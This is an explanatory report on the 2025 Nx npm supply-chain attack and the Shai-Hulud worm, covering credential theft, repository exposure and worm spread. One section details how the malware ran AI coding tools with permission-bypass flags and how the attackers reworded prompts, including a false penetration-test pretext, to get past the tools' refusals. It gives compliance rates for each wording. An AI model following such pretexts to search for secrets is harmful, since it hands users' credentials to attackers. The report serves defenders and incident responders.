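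The attackers asked for the full path of every matching file, listed one per line in a text file in the machine's temporary folder. No version of the request called for the files' contents, so a model could comply fully without seeing any passwords.

According to Gooding and colleagues, the script also saved the tools' output and uploaded it with everything else. Researchers could therefore find the models' refusals and the tools' error messages in the victims' public repositories, and the attackers could have read them too.

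The malware uploaded the stolen data after the AI search, so the search delayed the theft of everything else. Gooding and colleagues found that the main nx package gave the AI tools ten times as long as the supporting packages did, possibly to accommodate slow tools. A developer who stopped the installation during the search would probably have prevented the upload.

### How the attackers reworded the request

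The attackers rewrote their request to the AI coding tools several times on the evening of 26 August. The first version asked for a search for cryptocurrency wallets. It named the folders to start from, limited the search to eight levels of subfolders, and listed file names typical of wallets, private keys, .env files and SSH keys.

At 7:54 PM EDT, nearly an hour and a half after the first release, the attackers used a new request that falsely told the model it was carrying out an authorised penetration test, a simulated attack that an organisation commissions to find its own weaknesses. They no longer mentioned wallets. They asked for almost any text file, including documentation and licences, and told the model not to open the files or send them anywhere.

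The attackers later dropped the cover story and told the model it was a file-search agent looking for configuration files. Their last version, released at 8:37 PM, also excluded source code and asked the model to finish in a reasonable time.

Researchers disagree about which release contained which request. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) compared 11 of the 19 malicious versions and found four requests, with the plain file-search wording in version 21.7.0. Wiz describes three requests and assigns the penetration-test wording to 21.7.0. Wiz also places the wallet search in version 20.11.0, which McCarty did not analyze. If Wiz is right, the attackers returned to the wallet search at 8:16 PM.

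McCarty also ran all four requests on an isolated Mac, with the permission-bypass flags on.

| Request | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet search | Refused every time | Worked every time; 37,810 files listed |
| Penetration test | Worked every time; 181,071 files listed | Worked about half the time; 408,000 files listed in one run |
| File search | Worked in 2 of 10 runs; 587 files listed in one | Never worked |
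| File search without source code | 89 files listed; success rate unclear | Wrote the list in 2 of 5 runs |

In the summary, McCarty gives Claude a 50% success rate on the last request, but writes in the description of the tests that Claude seemed to find 89 files every time. McCarty also describes the listed files as potentially containing credentials, which is generous for the longest lists, since they covered nearly every kind of text file, including those in system folders.

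McCarty's tests seem to contradict Wiz's finding that the words "penetration testing" led to refusals on victims' machines. Both findings could be true, because a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. McCarty used one computer and does not say how often Claude received the penetration-testing request. Wiz gives no refusal rate for each wording, so its finding doesn't establish that this request was refused more often than the wallet search.

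The attackers had other problems besides refusals. In several of McCarty's runs, the tools searched only the folder they had started in, which was empty. The wallet search got past this limit in Gemini, apparently because it named folders elsewhere, which the vaguer requests did not. Gemini also sometimes reported that it could not write to the temporary folder and saved its list in the project folder, which the malware did not check.

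McCarty concludes that the attackers hadn't tested the later requests and were experimenting on their victims. They released four wordings of the request in about two hours, which supports this conclusion.

### How many searches succeeded

GitGuardian and Wiz both used the uploaded data to measure how far the AI searches got.

| Stage | GitGuardian | Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads studied | 1,079 | More than 1,000 |
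| Victims with at least one AI tool | 33% | About 50% |
| Requests refused | Not counted | Almost a quarter for Claude, a lower share for Gemini |
| Runs stopped by folder limits | Not counted | Almost a quarter for Gemini |
| Successful searches | 95 of 366 systems wrote the list | "Under a quarter of cases" |
| Files stolen through the lists | Not counted | More than 20,000 |
| Distinct valid secrets in those files | Not counted | Fewer than 100 |

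In GitGuardian's data, the malware tried to use an AI tool on 366 of 1,079 systems and succeeded on 95, which is 26% of the systems where it tried and about 9% of the total. GitGuardian suggests that many tools refused, and calls this an unintentional but valuable security control. It doesn't say how many of the 271 failures were refusals. Some of the 95 successes may have given the attackers nothing useful, because a tool could write an empty list or a list of harmless files.

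Wiz reports that some tools never began to search because the user's Claude account had run out of credit, a login failed, or Claude Code required the user to approve the bypass flag. It also reports that Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, refused about as often as Claude Code, and that Gemini's limit on folders applied even with its bypass flag on.

In many other cases, regardless of the tool, the search covered only Nx's own folder and gave the attackers 14 or 15 harmless Nx files. This is probably because npm runs a package's install script from that package's folder, so the tools treated that folder as their project. McCarty supposes that on machines infected through Nx Console, Gemini would have searched the project open in the editor, but Wiz's finding makes that doubtful, at least as a general rule.

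The results are mostly about Claude. Wiz reports that roughly 15% of victims had Gemini, 5% had Amazon Q, 15% had two or more tools, and 1% had all three (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q). These figures imply that more than nine in ten of the machines with any of the tools had Claude.

It is harder to say whether the two companies agree, because Wiz does not explain what it counts as a case. Its success rate is close to GitGuardian's 26% if it means machines with an AI tool, but could be more than twice GitGuardian's 9% if it means all victims. Wiz found stolen files in about a quarter of its sample (250 of just over a thousand uploads), which suggests that it means all victims. But some of those 250 uploads probably contained only Nx's own files, and Wiz may not have counted them as successes.

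Neither company explains how it identified AI tools, so the gap between 33% and 50% is also unexplained. One possible explanation is that GitGuardian's data included more build machines, which are less likely than developers' laptops to have such tools.

Both sets of figures leave out machines that uploaded nothing, which may include some where the search found too many files. The script encoded the listed files repeatedly, which more than tripled their size, and had to send them all in one upload. GitHub limits the size of uploads, so a list of 181,000 files could have made the upload fail and prevented the tokens from being sent too.

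### What the searches added to the theft

The 20,000 files came from 225 users and held fewer than one valid secret per 200 files. According to Wiz, most of these secrets were keys for AI services, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or for cloud platforms, such as AWS and Azure. Wiz had found no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, although the attackers asked for wallets first.

Wiz counted more than 2,000 secrets in the first phase, so the AI searches supplied less than 5% of them and ordinary code supplied nearly all the rest. Wiz found almost as many npm tokens that still worked after the first wave of attacks as valid secrets of all kinds in the AI-selected files.

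This comparison somewhat favours the ordinary code, because the malware needed a GitHub token to upload anything, so every victim in the data had lost at least one secret without AI. Wiz initially reported over a thousand valid GitHub tokens but only dozens of valid cloud credentials and npm tokens, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek. The extra cloud and AI keys look more substantial when compared with those dozens.

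Some accounts nevertheless overstate the role of the AI search. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a breach that began with the Nx malware. Its summary says the attackers used language models to harvest credentials and gain full control of the victim's cloud account. But its detailed description says only that the malware attempted an AI search, and attributes the attackers' entry to a stolen GitHub token. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, writes that the AI tool helped the malware find and steal GitHub and npm tokens, but in the published code, the script collected both directly. Mandiant does add that it doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

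### Would ordinary code have done better?

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that the attackers would have done better to generate the search code beforehand and put it in the malware. They could then have tested it. It would have run the same way every time, no model could have refused, and no AI company would have had a record of the request.

The argument is strongest for the wallet search, because that request already specified the folders, the file names and the depth. When McCarty gave the request to Gemini, the tool used "find", a standard search command on macOS and Linux. The attackers could have put that command in their script, and it would also have worked on the half or more of victims' machines that had no AI tool. The attackers got no files of this kind from those machines.

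The same test provides some evidence that an AI tool has an advantage over a fixed script. Gemini's first command failed because it used options that macOS doesn't support, but Gemini corrected the command and finished the search. A fixed script can do this only if its author has foreseen the problem. However, this problem was easy to foresee because the attackers knew they were targeting macOS and Linux.

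Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), based on an interview with McCarty, makes a broader claim for flexibility, saying that a model can use its training and the context of the machine to work out where secrets are likely to be. McCarty sees the technique as "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on the victim's machine. Okta's account is unreliable on basic facts, since it dates the attack to mid-September and says it began with phishing. The results also give little support to its claim about flexibility. The wallet search left the model few choices, and the broader requests often led to Nx's own files or to huge lists of irrelevant ones.

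A low success rate matters less when an attack reaches thousands of machines and the victims pay for the AI searches through their own accounts. The AI step was nearly free for the attackers, but where it failed, they missed whatever a working file search would have found.

The attackers may also have hoped to avoid detection. Socket, where Gooding and colleagues work, argues that conventional security tools have more trouble detecting malicious intent written in ordinary language than suspicious network addresses (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Wiz adds that a model may produce different commands on each run, which makes them harder to recognise. Analysts who run the malware in a test environment will see the search only if they have installed an AI tool there.

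These advantages could not have helped hide much of the Nx attack. The rest of the script stole data with readable code, and Socket's own scanner flagged the packages shortly after their release.

Researchers can also detect malware by the prompts it contains. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes how a team at the security company SentinelOne searched a year of samples on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, for keys to AI services and written prompts, which such malware often contains. The search for keys found more than 7,000 samples, and the search for prompts led to previously unidentified malware. The Nx malware needed no key because it used tools that were already logged in, but every version contained its full prompt.

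Wiz concludes that the attackers in these early cases used AI mainly for the novelty. No attacker has confirmed this, but it fits the poor preparation in the Nx case. Two later npm worms stole credentials with ordinary code but still targeted AI tools. Security Boulevard's *The Butlerian Jihad* (2026) describes one from April 2026 that checked a fixed list of locations for the tools' settings files, which sometimes contain access tokens, and collected them. JFrog found the other, which added hooks to AI tools.

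All the success rates come from the models and default settings of August and September 2025, so a similar search might do better today. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that attackers have moved towards more autonomous uses of AI, including in a cloud breach that led to mass credential theft in less than six hours.

### Was this the first attack of its kind?

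In *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, Harel (2025) calls the Nx attack the first known case in which attackers weaponised AI command-line tools. Snyk and Gooding et al. call it one of the first. Their caution was justified, because someone had tried this a month earlier.

In July 2025 an attacker who had obtained a GitHub token with excessive permissions added malicious code to Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon unknowingly included the code in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to start the Amazon Q command-line tool and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but AWS says a syntax error prevented this. The code did run when the extension started, but its call to the AI tool failed, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database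 of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

Amazon therefore distributed an attack of this type before the Nx attackers did. The Nx attack is the earliest described here in which AI coding tools on victims' machines did what the attackers asked and helped them steal files. The Nx script called Amazon Q with the same two options as the July code but put the word "chat" before them, which is missing from the command Wiz quoted. The Nx attackers may have learned to add it from the earlier failure or from the tool's instructions.

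Other malware had already called language models without using a coding tool on the victim's machine. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) identifies PROMPTSTEAL (also called LameHug) as the first such malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group saw in a live operation. APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used it against Ukraine in June 2025. The malware prompted a model hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, to write Windows commands, then ran the output. It probably used stolen access tokens to reach the model.

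MalTerminal may be even older. It used an interface that OpenAI has since retired, which suggests it dates from before November 2023, according to eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory*. That article presents it as a sign that attackers are experimenting in the real world, but Dataconomy (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in a live attack. It could have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised security tests.

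| Malware | Date | AI it called | Purpose | Known use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Probably before November 2023 | GPT-4, through OpenAI's service | Write ransomware or remote-access code | None in a live attack | eSecurity Planet, Dataconomy |
| PROMPTFLUX | June 2025 | Gemini, through Google's service | Rewrite its own code to avoid detection | Experimental, unable to compromise a device | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
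| PROMPTSTEAL (LameHug) | June 2025 | A Qwen model, through Hugging Face | Write commands to collect documents and system information | Attacks on Ukraine | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Code in the Amazon Q extension | July 2025 | Amazon Q on the user's machine | Delete files and cloud resources | Distributed, but failed to run the AI tool | AWS |
| Nx malware | 26 August 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on the victim's machine | List files to steal | Ran on victims' machines | Wiz |
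| PromptLock | Reported 27 August 2025 | A model running locally | Write code to search, steal and encrypt files | Academic project | Wiz |

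## What were the stolen Nx credentials used for afterwards?

Within two days of the Nx attack, someone was using stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. At one company, intruders used a developer's stolen token to gain full control of a cloud account in under 72 hours. Both were possible because many of the stolen tokens kept working for days.

### How long the tokens worked

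Wiz tested the leaked GitHub tokens several times in the days after the attack. The table shows the results alongside the main events of that week.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:32 | Attackers publish the first malicious Nx packages |
| 27 August, 02:44 | npm removes most of them |
| 27 August, 09:05 | GitHub begins hiding the repositories with stolen data |
| 28 August, morning | Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still work |
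| 28 August, about 16:00, to 29 August, about 02:00 | An attacker makes victims' private repositories public |
| 29 August, evening | Almost 80% of the tokens still work |
| By the evening of 30 August | GitHub cancels leaked tokens in bulk, after which roughly 5% still work |
| 31 August, evening | Two stolen accounts begin publishing one organisation's code |

Only about one token in ten stopped working between the morning of 28 August and the evening of the 29th, despite the Nx team's warnings. GitGuardian (2025) thought it highly likely that the developers didn't know about the leak.

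GitHub's bulk cancellation was far more effective, but it came more than two days after GitHub began hiding the repositories. GitHub could in principle have read the tokens in those repositories and cancelled many of them immediately. Wiz gives no reason for the delay, but says organisations can find traces of the cancellation in their GitHub audit logs, as entries showing that GitHub staff withdrew a credential's authorisation.

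The npm tokens lasted longer, and over 40% of those leaked, almost 100 in all, still worked when Wiz published its study on 3 September. On the night of the attack, npm had cancelled the tokens of everyone who could publish Nx packages, but not those stolen from people who had installed the packages. Researchers suspect that the Shai-Hulud worm started with such tokens about two weeks after the study.

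### The second and third phases

On 28 August an attacker began making victims' private repositories public and renaming them "s1ngularity-repository-" followed by five random letters. Brian Kohan, a software architect at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Adnan Khan first disclosed this second phase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*. Khan, a researcher, had warned about Nx's flawed workflow a week earlier.

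The attacker used a Python script and connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The script apparently handled one repository at a time. In its earlier report, Wiz counted more than 5,500 repositories exposed over about ten hours, or one every six or seven seconds. Wiz later raised its total to over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations. One organisation had more than 700 repositories exposed.

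GitGuardian's total is much higher, at 10,767 repositories. GitGuardian used GitHub's public record of events, which logs each time a repository becomes public. Timing can't explain the gap, because GitGuardian published its figure on 29 August and Wiz published its lower one several days later. Wiz's figure is a minimum, and GitGuardian may have counted some repositories twice if their owners made them private and the attacker exposed them again. Neither company has explained the difference.

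A small number of tokens could do this much damage because developers commonly use one GitHub account for their own projects and their employer's, and the employer gives that account access to its private repositories. A token from the account can carry the same access, sometimes to several organisations. Wiz told The Hacker News (2025) that the second phase used only a small subset of the leaked tokens that were still valid.

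Making the repositories private again did not always undo the exposure. The security company StepSecurity found that the attackers also copied organisations' repositories into compromised user accounts, where the copies stayed available after the organisation had secured the originals. Its instructions for victims, as Infosecurity Magazine reports them, therefore go well beyond changing a setting. An organisation should:

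- make its repositories private again;
- disconnect the affected users while it deals with the problem;
- cancel all of those users' tokens and keys, along with the access they have given to other applications;
- delete the copies in their accounts.

It's unclear why the attackers published the code. With a working token they could have downloaded it quietly, and publishing it alerted victims and researchers. They may have published it for convenience, because anyone can download a public repository without logging in and the attackers don't need their own server to store it. Wiz gives a similar reason for the first phase, in which the malware stored the stolen data in the victims' GitHub accounts.

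It is also unclear whether the Nx attackers carried out the second phase. Wiz could not confirm it, because another group could have copied the tokens while they were public. The repository names are weak evidence of a link, since anyone who had followed the news could have imitated them.

The second phase ended at about 02:00 UTC on 29 August, when around four fifths of the leaked tokens still worked, so GitHub's bulk cancellation cannot be the reason it stopped. The cancellation may have limited what came next. In the third phase, which began on the evening of 31 August, the attackers used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories from a single organisation, with names ending in "_bak" and the description "S1ngularity". They may have used some of the few tokens that GitHub had missed, or other credentials for the same accounts. They may also have downloaded the code before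 the cancellation and uploaded it afterwards, but Wiz doesn't say which of these happened.

### What the private code gave away

When the attackers made a private repository public, they could expose years of passwords and keys at once. Developers often leave these in private code because they expect only colleagues to read it. Deleting a key from the current version doesn't necessarily remove it, since a repository normally keeps its earlier versions.

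GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of the newly public repositories, and 11,168 of the secrets still worked. That is about ten times the number of working secrets it had found in the first phase, although GitGuardian doesn't say whether it removed duplicates from the second count as it had from the first. Wiz also reports thousands of valid credentials in the exposed code.

Around 20% of the exposed repositories contained secrets, which GitGuardian described as "far beyond what we usually see". It was probably comparing them with the public repositories it normally monitors. The share was fairly ordinary by the standard of private repositories. In 2026 GitGuardian reported that 32.2% of private repositories contain at least one secret, and that they hold six times as many credentials as public ones.

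These extra secrets made the clean-up much larger. A developer whose laptop ran the Nx malware might have had a few tokens to replace, but an employer whose private code became public had to search every exposed repository for credentials and replace any it found, including keys to systems unrelated to Nx. Cancelling the developer's GitHub token did not disable those keys.

Google Cloud describes similar intrusions by other attackers in the second half of 2025. They used stolen GitHub tokens to read a victim's code, where they found application and database tokens that gave them further access. Google Cloud doesn't connect these cases to Nx.

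### Why employers often did not know

The Nx team sent its warnings to developers' own accounts because the first leaks were there. The warnings helped an employer only if the developer read them, realised that work credentials were involved and told someone.

The employer's logs became useful once the attackers reached its own repositories. Wiz told organisations to look for visibility changes on any repository with "s1ngularity" in its name, and for a single user downloading many repositories in a short time. By the time a company found the first sign, its code had already been exposed. For an earlier warning, GitGuardian recommends planting decoy credentials in private repositories and setting off an alarm when anyone tries to use one.

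Outside researchers also had trouble reaching the right people. GitGuardian sent 482 emails to developers about the second phase. Before it could contact anyone about the secrets leaked in the first phase, it had to work out which company each one belonged to, because a key in a developer's files may not include the employer's name.

### From one token to a company's cloud account

The most detailed account of a later intrusion comes from Google Cloud, whose incident responders at Mandiant investigated it. Google does not name the victim. It calls the intruders UNC6426, a label for a cluster of activity that it has not tied to a known group. The attack went as follows:

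1. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which installed a malicious Nx package. The malware uploaded the employee's GitHub token to a public repository.
2. Later that day, someone used the token to send the first unauthorised requests to the company's GitHub environment.
3. Two days after the infection, UNC6426 explored that environment with a tool that extracts secrets by adding malicious workflows. This gave the group the credentials of a service account, which is an account for automated jobs.
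4. A day later, the group used the service account to get temporary credentials for the company's production environment on AWS.
5. These credentials belonged to a role meant for deploying software, but the role could also create other roles. UNC6426 used it to create one with full administrator rights.
6. As administrators, the intruders copied files from the company's cloud storage, deleted production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. They also renamed all of the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public.

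The intruders did not need a permanent AWS key in step 4 because the company had set up AWS to accept proof of identity from its GitHub workflows and issue temporary credentials in return, much as npm does in trusted publishing. This protects a company against the theft of a stored key, but it doesn't help much once intruders can run their own workflows in a repository that AWS trusts.

The company noticed the activity three days after the infection and, according to Google, quickly removed the intruders' access. By then the intruders had destroyed data.

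Google says an unknown group sent the first requests in step 2 and attributes the later steps to UNC6426, but it doesn't explain why it distinguishes them. Two groups may have used the same public token, as Wiz thought possible in the second phase, or one group may have taken all the steps and Google lacked the evidence to connect them. The names of the exposed repositories followed the pattern of the second phase, but Google doesn't say whether UNC6426 also attacked the other victims.

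Google withheld the exact dates, but the name of the first repository narrows them down. It ended in "-1", which Wiz traces to the last two malicious versions of Nx. The attackers released these at 00:37 UTC on 27 August, and npm removed them about two hours later. If the infection happened in that period, UNC6426 had administrator rights by the early hours of 30 August. GitHub may not have cancelled the developer's token by then. Even cancelling it would not have been enough, because the intruders also had a service account and an AWS role that they had created.

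Google identifies several places where the company could have stopped the attack. A GitHub token limited to a few repositories would have given the intruders less to explore, and a deployment role without permission to create other roles would have delayed or blocked their route to administrator rights. An alert when an automated account created an administrator would at least have revealed them sooner. Google also advises developers to keep tokens in an encrypted store instead of a plain text file. That is sensible, but it would not have been enough against the Nx malware, which could get the token through the GitHub command-line program wherever it was stored.

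This is one case, and nobody has published a count of Nx victims who suffered anything similar. Software supply chain attacks were the way in for only 3% of the cloud-related cases Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025. Still, this Nx case shows why removing a malicious package doesn't end an incident. The intruders did all their serious damage after the Nx packages were gone from npm, using credentials that still worked.

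GitHub faced the same problem in its own systems in May 2026, after a separate attack put a malicious version of Nx Console on the extension marketplaces. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) reports that the extension ran on an employee's device and that the attacker took about 3,800 internal repositories. Alexis Wales, GitHub's chief information security officer, writes in *Investigation update* that the company replaced its critical secrets on a Monday and into Tuesday, starting with those that could do the most harm. GitHub was still examining its logs and checking the replacements when Wales wrote.

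## How did the Shai-Hulud worm spread in September 2025?

Shai-Hulud spread by using stolen npm tokens. When it found a token, it published copies of itself in packages that the token's owner maintained, and anyone who installed those packages could have their own tokens stolen. The attackers did not have to pick each victim, but they did release several new versions of the worm.

### The copying loop

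Eriksen (2025), in *S1ngularity/nx attackers strike again*, sets out the worm's logic, and Pandya, van der Zee and Brown (2025), in *Updated and Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Targets CrowdStrike npm Packages*, compare its successive versions. Eriksen works at the Belgian security company Aikido, the others at Socket. Together, their accounts give this sequence:

1. Someone installed an infected package, and npm ran its postinstall script, a file called bundle.js.
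2. The script collected environment variables, GitHub and npm tokens, and cloud keys. On a machine in the cloud, it also asked the provider's metadata service, which hands out short-lived credentials to programs running there.
3. It downloaded and ran TruffleHog, a legitimate program that companies use to find secrets left in their own files.
4. It tested any npm token by asking npm which user the token belonged to.
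5. If the token worked, the script looked up the packages its owner could publish.
6. It downloaded a copy of each package, put bundle.js inside, added a command to run it on installation, and raised the last part of the version number by one.
7. It published the result in the owner's name, ready for the next person to install.

The small version number change in step 6 helped the worm spread because common version ranges accept such releases. The worm also changed only the published package, so a maintainer who checked the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

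According to Trend Micro, another security company, the worm downloaded the newest TruffleHog release for the victim's operating system and deleted it after the scan. CISA and Unit 42 list Microsoft's Azure among the cloud services the worm searched, but Pandya and colleagues found that from the second version on, it searched Google Cloud instead.

The Nx malware also stole npm tokens, but it only uploaded them. The Nx attackers published all 19 malicious versions themselves with a single token, so their malware reached only people who installed Nx packages. Shai-Hulud immediately used each token to publish infected packages from the machine where it found the token, which made it a worm. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) calls the worm the first successful self-propagating attack on npm.

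The worm still depended on the attackers, because it needed a steady supply of new tokens and could not change its own code. Pandya and colleagues found seven versions of the script, the last about 31 hours after the first, and concluded that the attackers had written each one and started the worm several times. Most of the changes made the worm quieter or less likely to crash, but from the fourth version on, it also infected up to 20 packages per maintainer instead of 10. Eriksen told Krebs on Security that it chose the most popular ones.

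### What the worm did on GitHub

If the worm found a GitHub token, it created a public repository called "Shai-Hulud" in the victim's account and uploaded the machine's secrets to it. The Nx malware had worked in much the same way, and both encoded the data without encrypting it.

The worm also added a workflow to repositories that the victim could change, which let it steal secrets it could not have found by searching the developer's laptop. According to Trend Micro, it listed the repositories the victim owned or could use as a collaborator or organisation member, created a branch called "shai-hulud" in each, and put the workflow there. When the workflow ran, it sent the repository's secrets to an address at webhook.site and wrote an encoded copy to the run's log.

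Webhook.site soon shut down the attackers' address because they had reached the free plan's limit of 100 requests. But Wiz found GitHub tokens, npm credentials and keys for other services in logs that were still accessible when it published its report.

Finally, the worm copied private repositories to new public ones, with "-migration" added to their names. Trend Micro says it copied the whole history, so passwords that developers had deleted years earlier became public too. Eriksen says the worm made the private repositories themselves public, but Wiz saw new repositories that started as private and became public moments later. Wiz and Trend Micro say the copies went to an account the attacker controlled. This probably means the victim's own account, because Wiz tells companies to look for the copies in their developers' accounts.

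| What Wiz found | Extent |
|---|---|
| Users with secrets in a "Shai-Hulud" repository | 36 |
| Users whose private repositories the worm had copied | 8 |
| Further repositories with a "shai-hulud" branch | 64 |

Pandya and colleagues counted nearly 700 public repositories labelled "Shai-Hulud Migration". Both findings can be right because one developer may have access to hundreds of repositories.

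The worm is known to have leaked secrets from far fewer people than the Nx attack, in which Wiz counted more than 1,700 affected users. The worm's figures are minimums, though. Wiz had trouble finding the added workflows because GitHub's search does not cover deleted branches or the contents of files on them. A victim with an npm token but no GitHub token would also be missing from the table.

The security company StepSecurity found that the worm deliberately skipped Windows, according to Krebs on Security. But it may have skipped only some of its steps there, because in the code that Pandya and colleagues print, the worm creates the public repository before it checks for Linux or macOS.

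### Did it use AI tools?

None of these analyses describes the September worm calling an AI coding tool. The code that Pandya and colleagues print gathers results from GitHub, npm, cloud services and TruffleHog, and has no entry for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. TruffleHog, which can't refuse a request as an AI tool can, did the searching for secrets that the Nx attackers had given to AI.

The attackers may have used AI to help write the worm. Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence that a language model helped write one of its shell scripts, because the script contained explanatory comments and emojis. Wiz also thought one part of the worm looked AI-generated, but said another part lacked that style and might have come from elsewhere. Comments and emojis are weak evidence, since people write them too. If the attackers did use AI this way, they used it before the attack and not on the victims'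 machines.

### What determines how fast such a worm spreads

A simple calculation shows why some packages start an outbreak and others don't. On average, one infected package leads to this many new ones:

**new infections = installations before removal × share of installations that yield a usable publish token × packages infected per token**

All the numbers in the table are invented. Suppose that 200 machines install an infected package before npm removes it, that one in 200 machines holds a usable publish token, and that each token gives publish access to five packages.

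| Change | Installations | Share with a usable token | Packages per token | New infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1 in 200 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster removal, or slower adoption of new releases | 20 | 1 in 200 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Fewer stored tokens that work without a person's approval | 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Tokens limited to one package each | 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 | 1 |
| All three factors halved | 100 | 1 in 400 | 2.5 | 0.625 |

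With no defences, one infected package leads to 5 new infections, then 25, 125 and 625. If each infected package instead leads to an average of 0.5 new infections, each round is half the size of the one before, and a single infected package leads to only one more on average before the worm dies out. The average must be below 1 for the worm to die out, so limiting each token to one package would not be quite enough in this example. Three modest improvements would be enough together, though none would stop the worm alone.

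Other defences fit into the same formula. Blocking install scripts lowers the share of installations that yield a token, because the script that steals tokens never runs. Nicholas Weaver told Krebs on Security that npm should require a person to approve every release with a phishing-resistant second factor. That would also lower the share, since a stolen token would no longer be enough to publish. If npm recognises and rejects the worm's uploads, the number of packages per token falls to zero.

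The attackers raised the limit from 10 packages per maintainer to 20, which affected the third factor only for maintainers with more than ten packages. Choosing the most popular packages probably helped more, because it led to more installations in the next round.

Real outbreaks spread less evenly than the averages suggest. @ctrl/tinycolor, the best-known package the worm infected, had 2.2 million downloads a week, or about 13,000 an hour. Many of these would have been automated builds with no publish token, but a few hours could still have exposed far more machines than an obscure package would in a month. Other stolen tokens give the worm no new packages to infect, because it has already infected everything their owner publishes. The worm then publishes the same packages again. The list by Pandya and colleagues includes 17 malicious versions of one package, @operato/board.

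The total number of infected packages doesn't show whether each one led, on average, to more than one new infection. If attackers start the worm in 50 packages and each infected package leads to an average of 0.75 new ones, the worm will die out, but only after infecting about 200 packages in total. Nobody has published a count that separates the packages the attackers infected themselves from those the worm infected on its own.

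### From seven packages to hundreds of releases

The worm spread in bursts over less than two days. The table follows the timeline by Pandya and colleagues, whose counts mix packages and versions.

| Time (UTC) | Malicious releases | Version of the worm |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September, 17:58 | 7, in under a minute | 1 |
| 14 September, 18:35 | A small burst | 2 |
| 14 September, 20:29–20:45 | More than 25 | 3 |
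| 14 September, 21:01–21:03 | About 17 | 4 |
| 15 September, 01:12 | About 10 | 4 |
| 15 September, 02:11–13:14 | More than 100 | 5 |
| 15 September, 19:52–23:43 | More than 50 | 6 |
| 16 September, 01:14 | Nearly 100, including CrowdStrike's | 7 |
| 16 September, 02:32 | About 20 | 7 |
| 16 September, 03:18–07:11 | About 90 | 6 |
| 16 September, 07:41 | A handful | 5 |
| 16 September, 10:57–11:09 | More @operato releases | 6 |

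The last rows are the best evidence that the worm could spread without help. Versions 5 and 6 reappeared after the attackers had released version 7. Pandya and colleagues think this was probably because older copies had spread to new accounts, not because the attackers had gone back to old code.

The worm came to public attention through @ctrl/tinycolor, a small library for handling colours. A developer with the username franky47 noticed the malicious release and reported it in a GitHub issue, according to Kurmi's *ctrl/tinycolor and 40+ NPM Packages Compromised* (2025). The timeline shows that this package was not among the first seven infected, although *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), an alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, says the campaign began with it.

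The worm also infected packages published by CrowdStrike, a security company. Socket counted at least 25 of them, Krebs on Security reports. CrowdStrike said it had removed the malicious packages and replaced its keys, and that its main product, the Falcon sensor, did not use the packages.

Published totals appear to jump from 187 packages to more than 500 within a week, but most of that jump comes from a change in what people counted:

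- On 15 September, Socket's *Malicious update to @ctrl/tinycolor on npm is part of a supply-chain attack* (2025) reported more than 40 packages.
- On 16 September, Krebs on Security reported at least 187. Eriksen lists exactly that many different package names.
- On the same day, Pandya and colleagues reported nearly 500. Their full list has 526 entries, and although they call these packages, each entry is one version of a package.
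- On 23 September, CISA reported over 500 packages and cited Socket and StepSecurity. CSA Singapore reported over 180 that day.

Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, a reposted news story, gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. It is a weak source, but both figures fit the others well. CISA's "over 500 packages" therefore probably refers to versions, and the number of different packages was closer to 200. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, repeats the figure of over 500 in *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

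### How the spread stopped

According to *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub removed the 500 or more compromised packages, which ended new installations from npm, and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware. Blocking suited this worm because it could not rewrite itself. Every copy of a version carried the same script, so npm had only seven scripts to recognise. The same filter could miss a rewritten worm, and the attackers' November version used new files.

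GitHub could probably have acted sooner. It says it learned of the attack on 14 September but does not give the hour. Even if it learned at the very end of that day in California, 07:00 UTC on 15 September, that was about 18 hours before the largest burst. Datadog Security Labs also criticises npm for being slow to remove malicious versions.

The worm may also have been running short of tokens. Pandya and colleagues expected it to run out of credentials eventually. On 16 September, Eriksen told Krebs on Security that new versions still appeared occasionally, but that no new package had been compromised in about six hours. He warned that a single accidental infection could restart the spread. GitHub credits "timely action" by itself and by open source maintainers, but it has not published the dates of its removals or the number of uploads it blocked, so outsiders cannot tell how much each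 step contributed.

The worm kept spreading after the webhook.site address failed. The attackers could no longer receive secrets through that address, but the worm needed only npm to copy itself.

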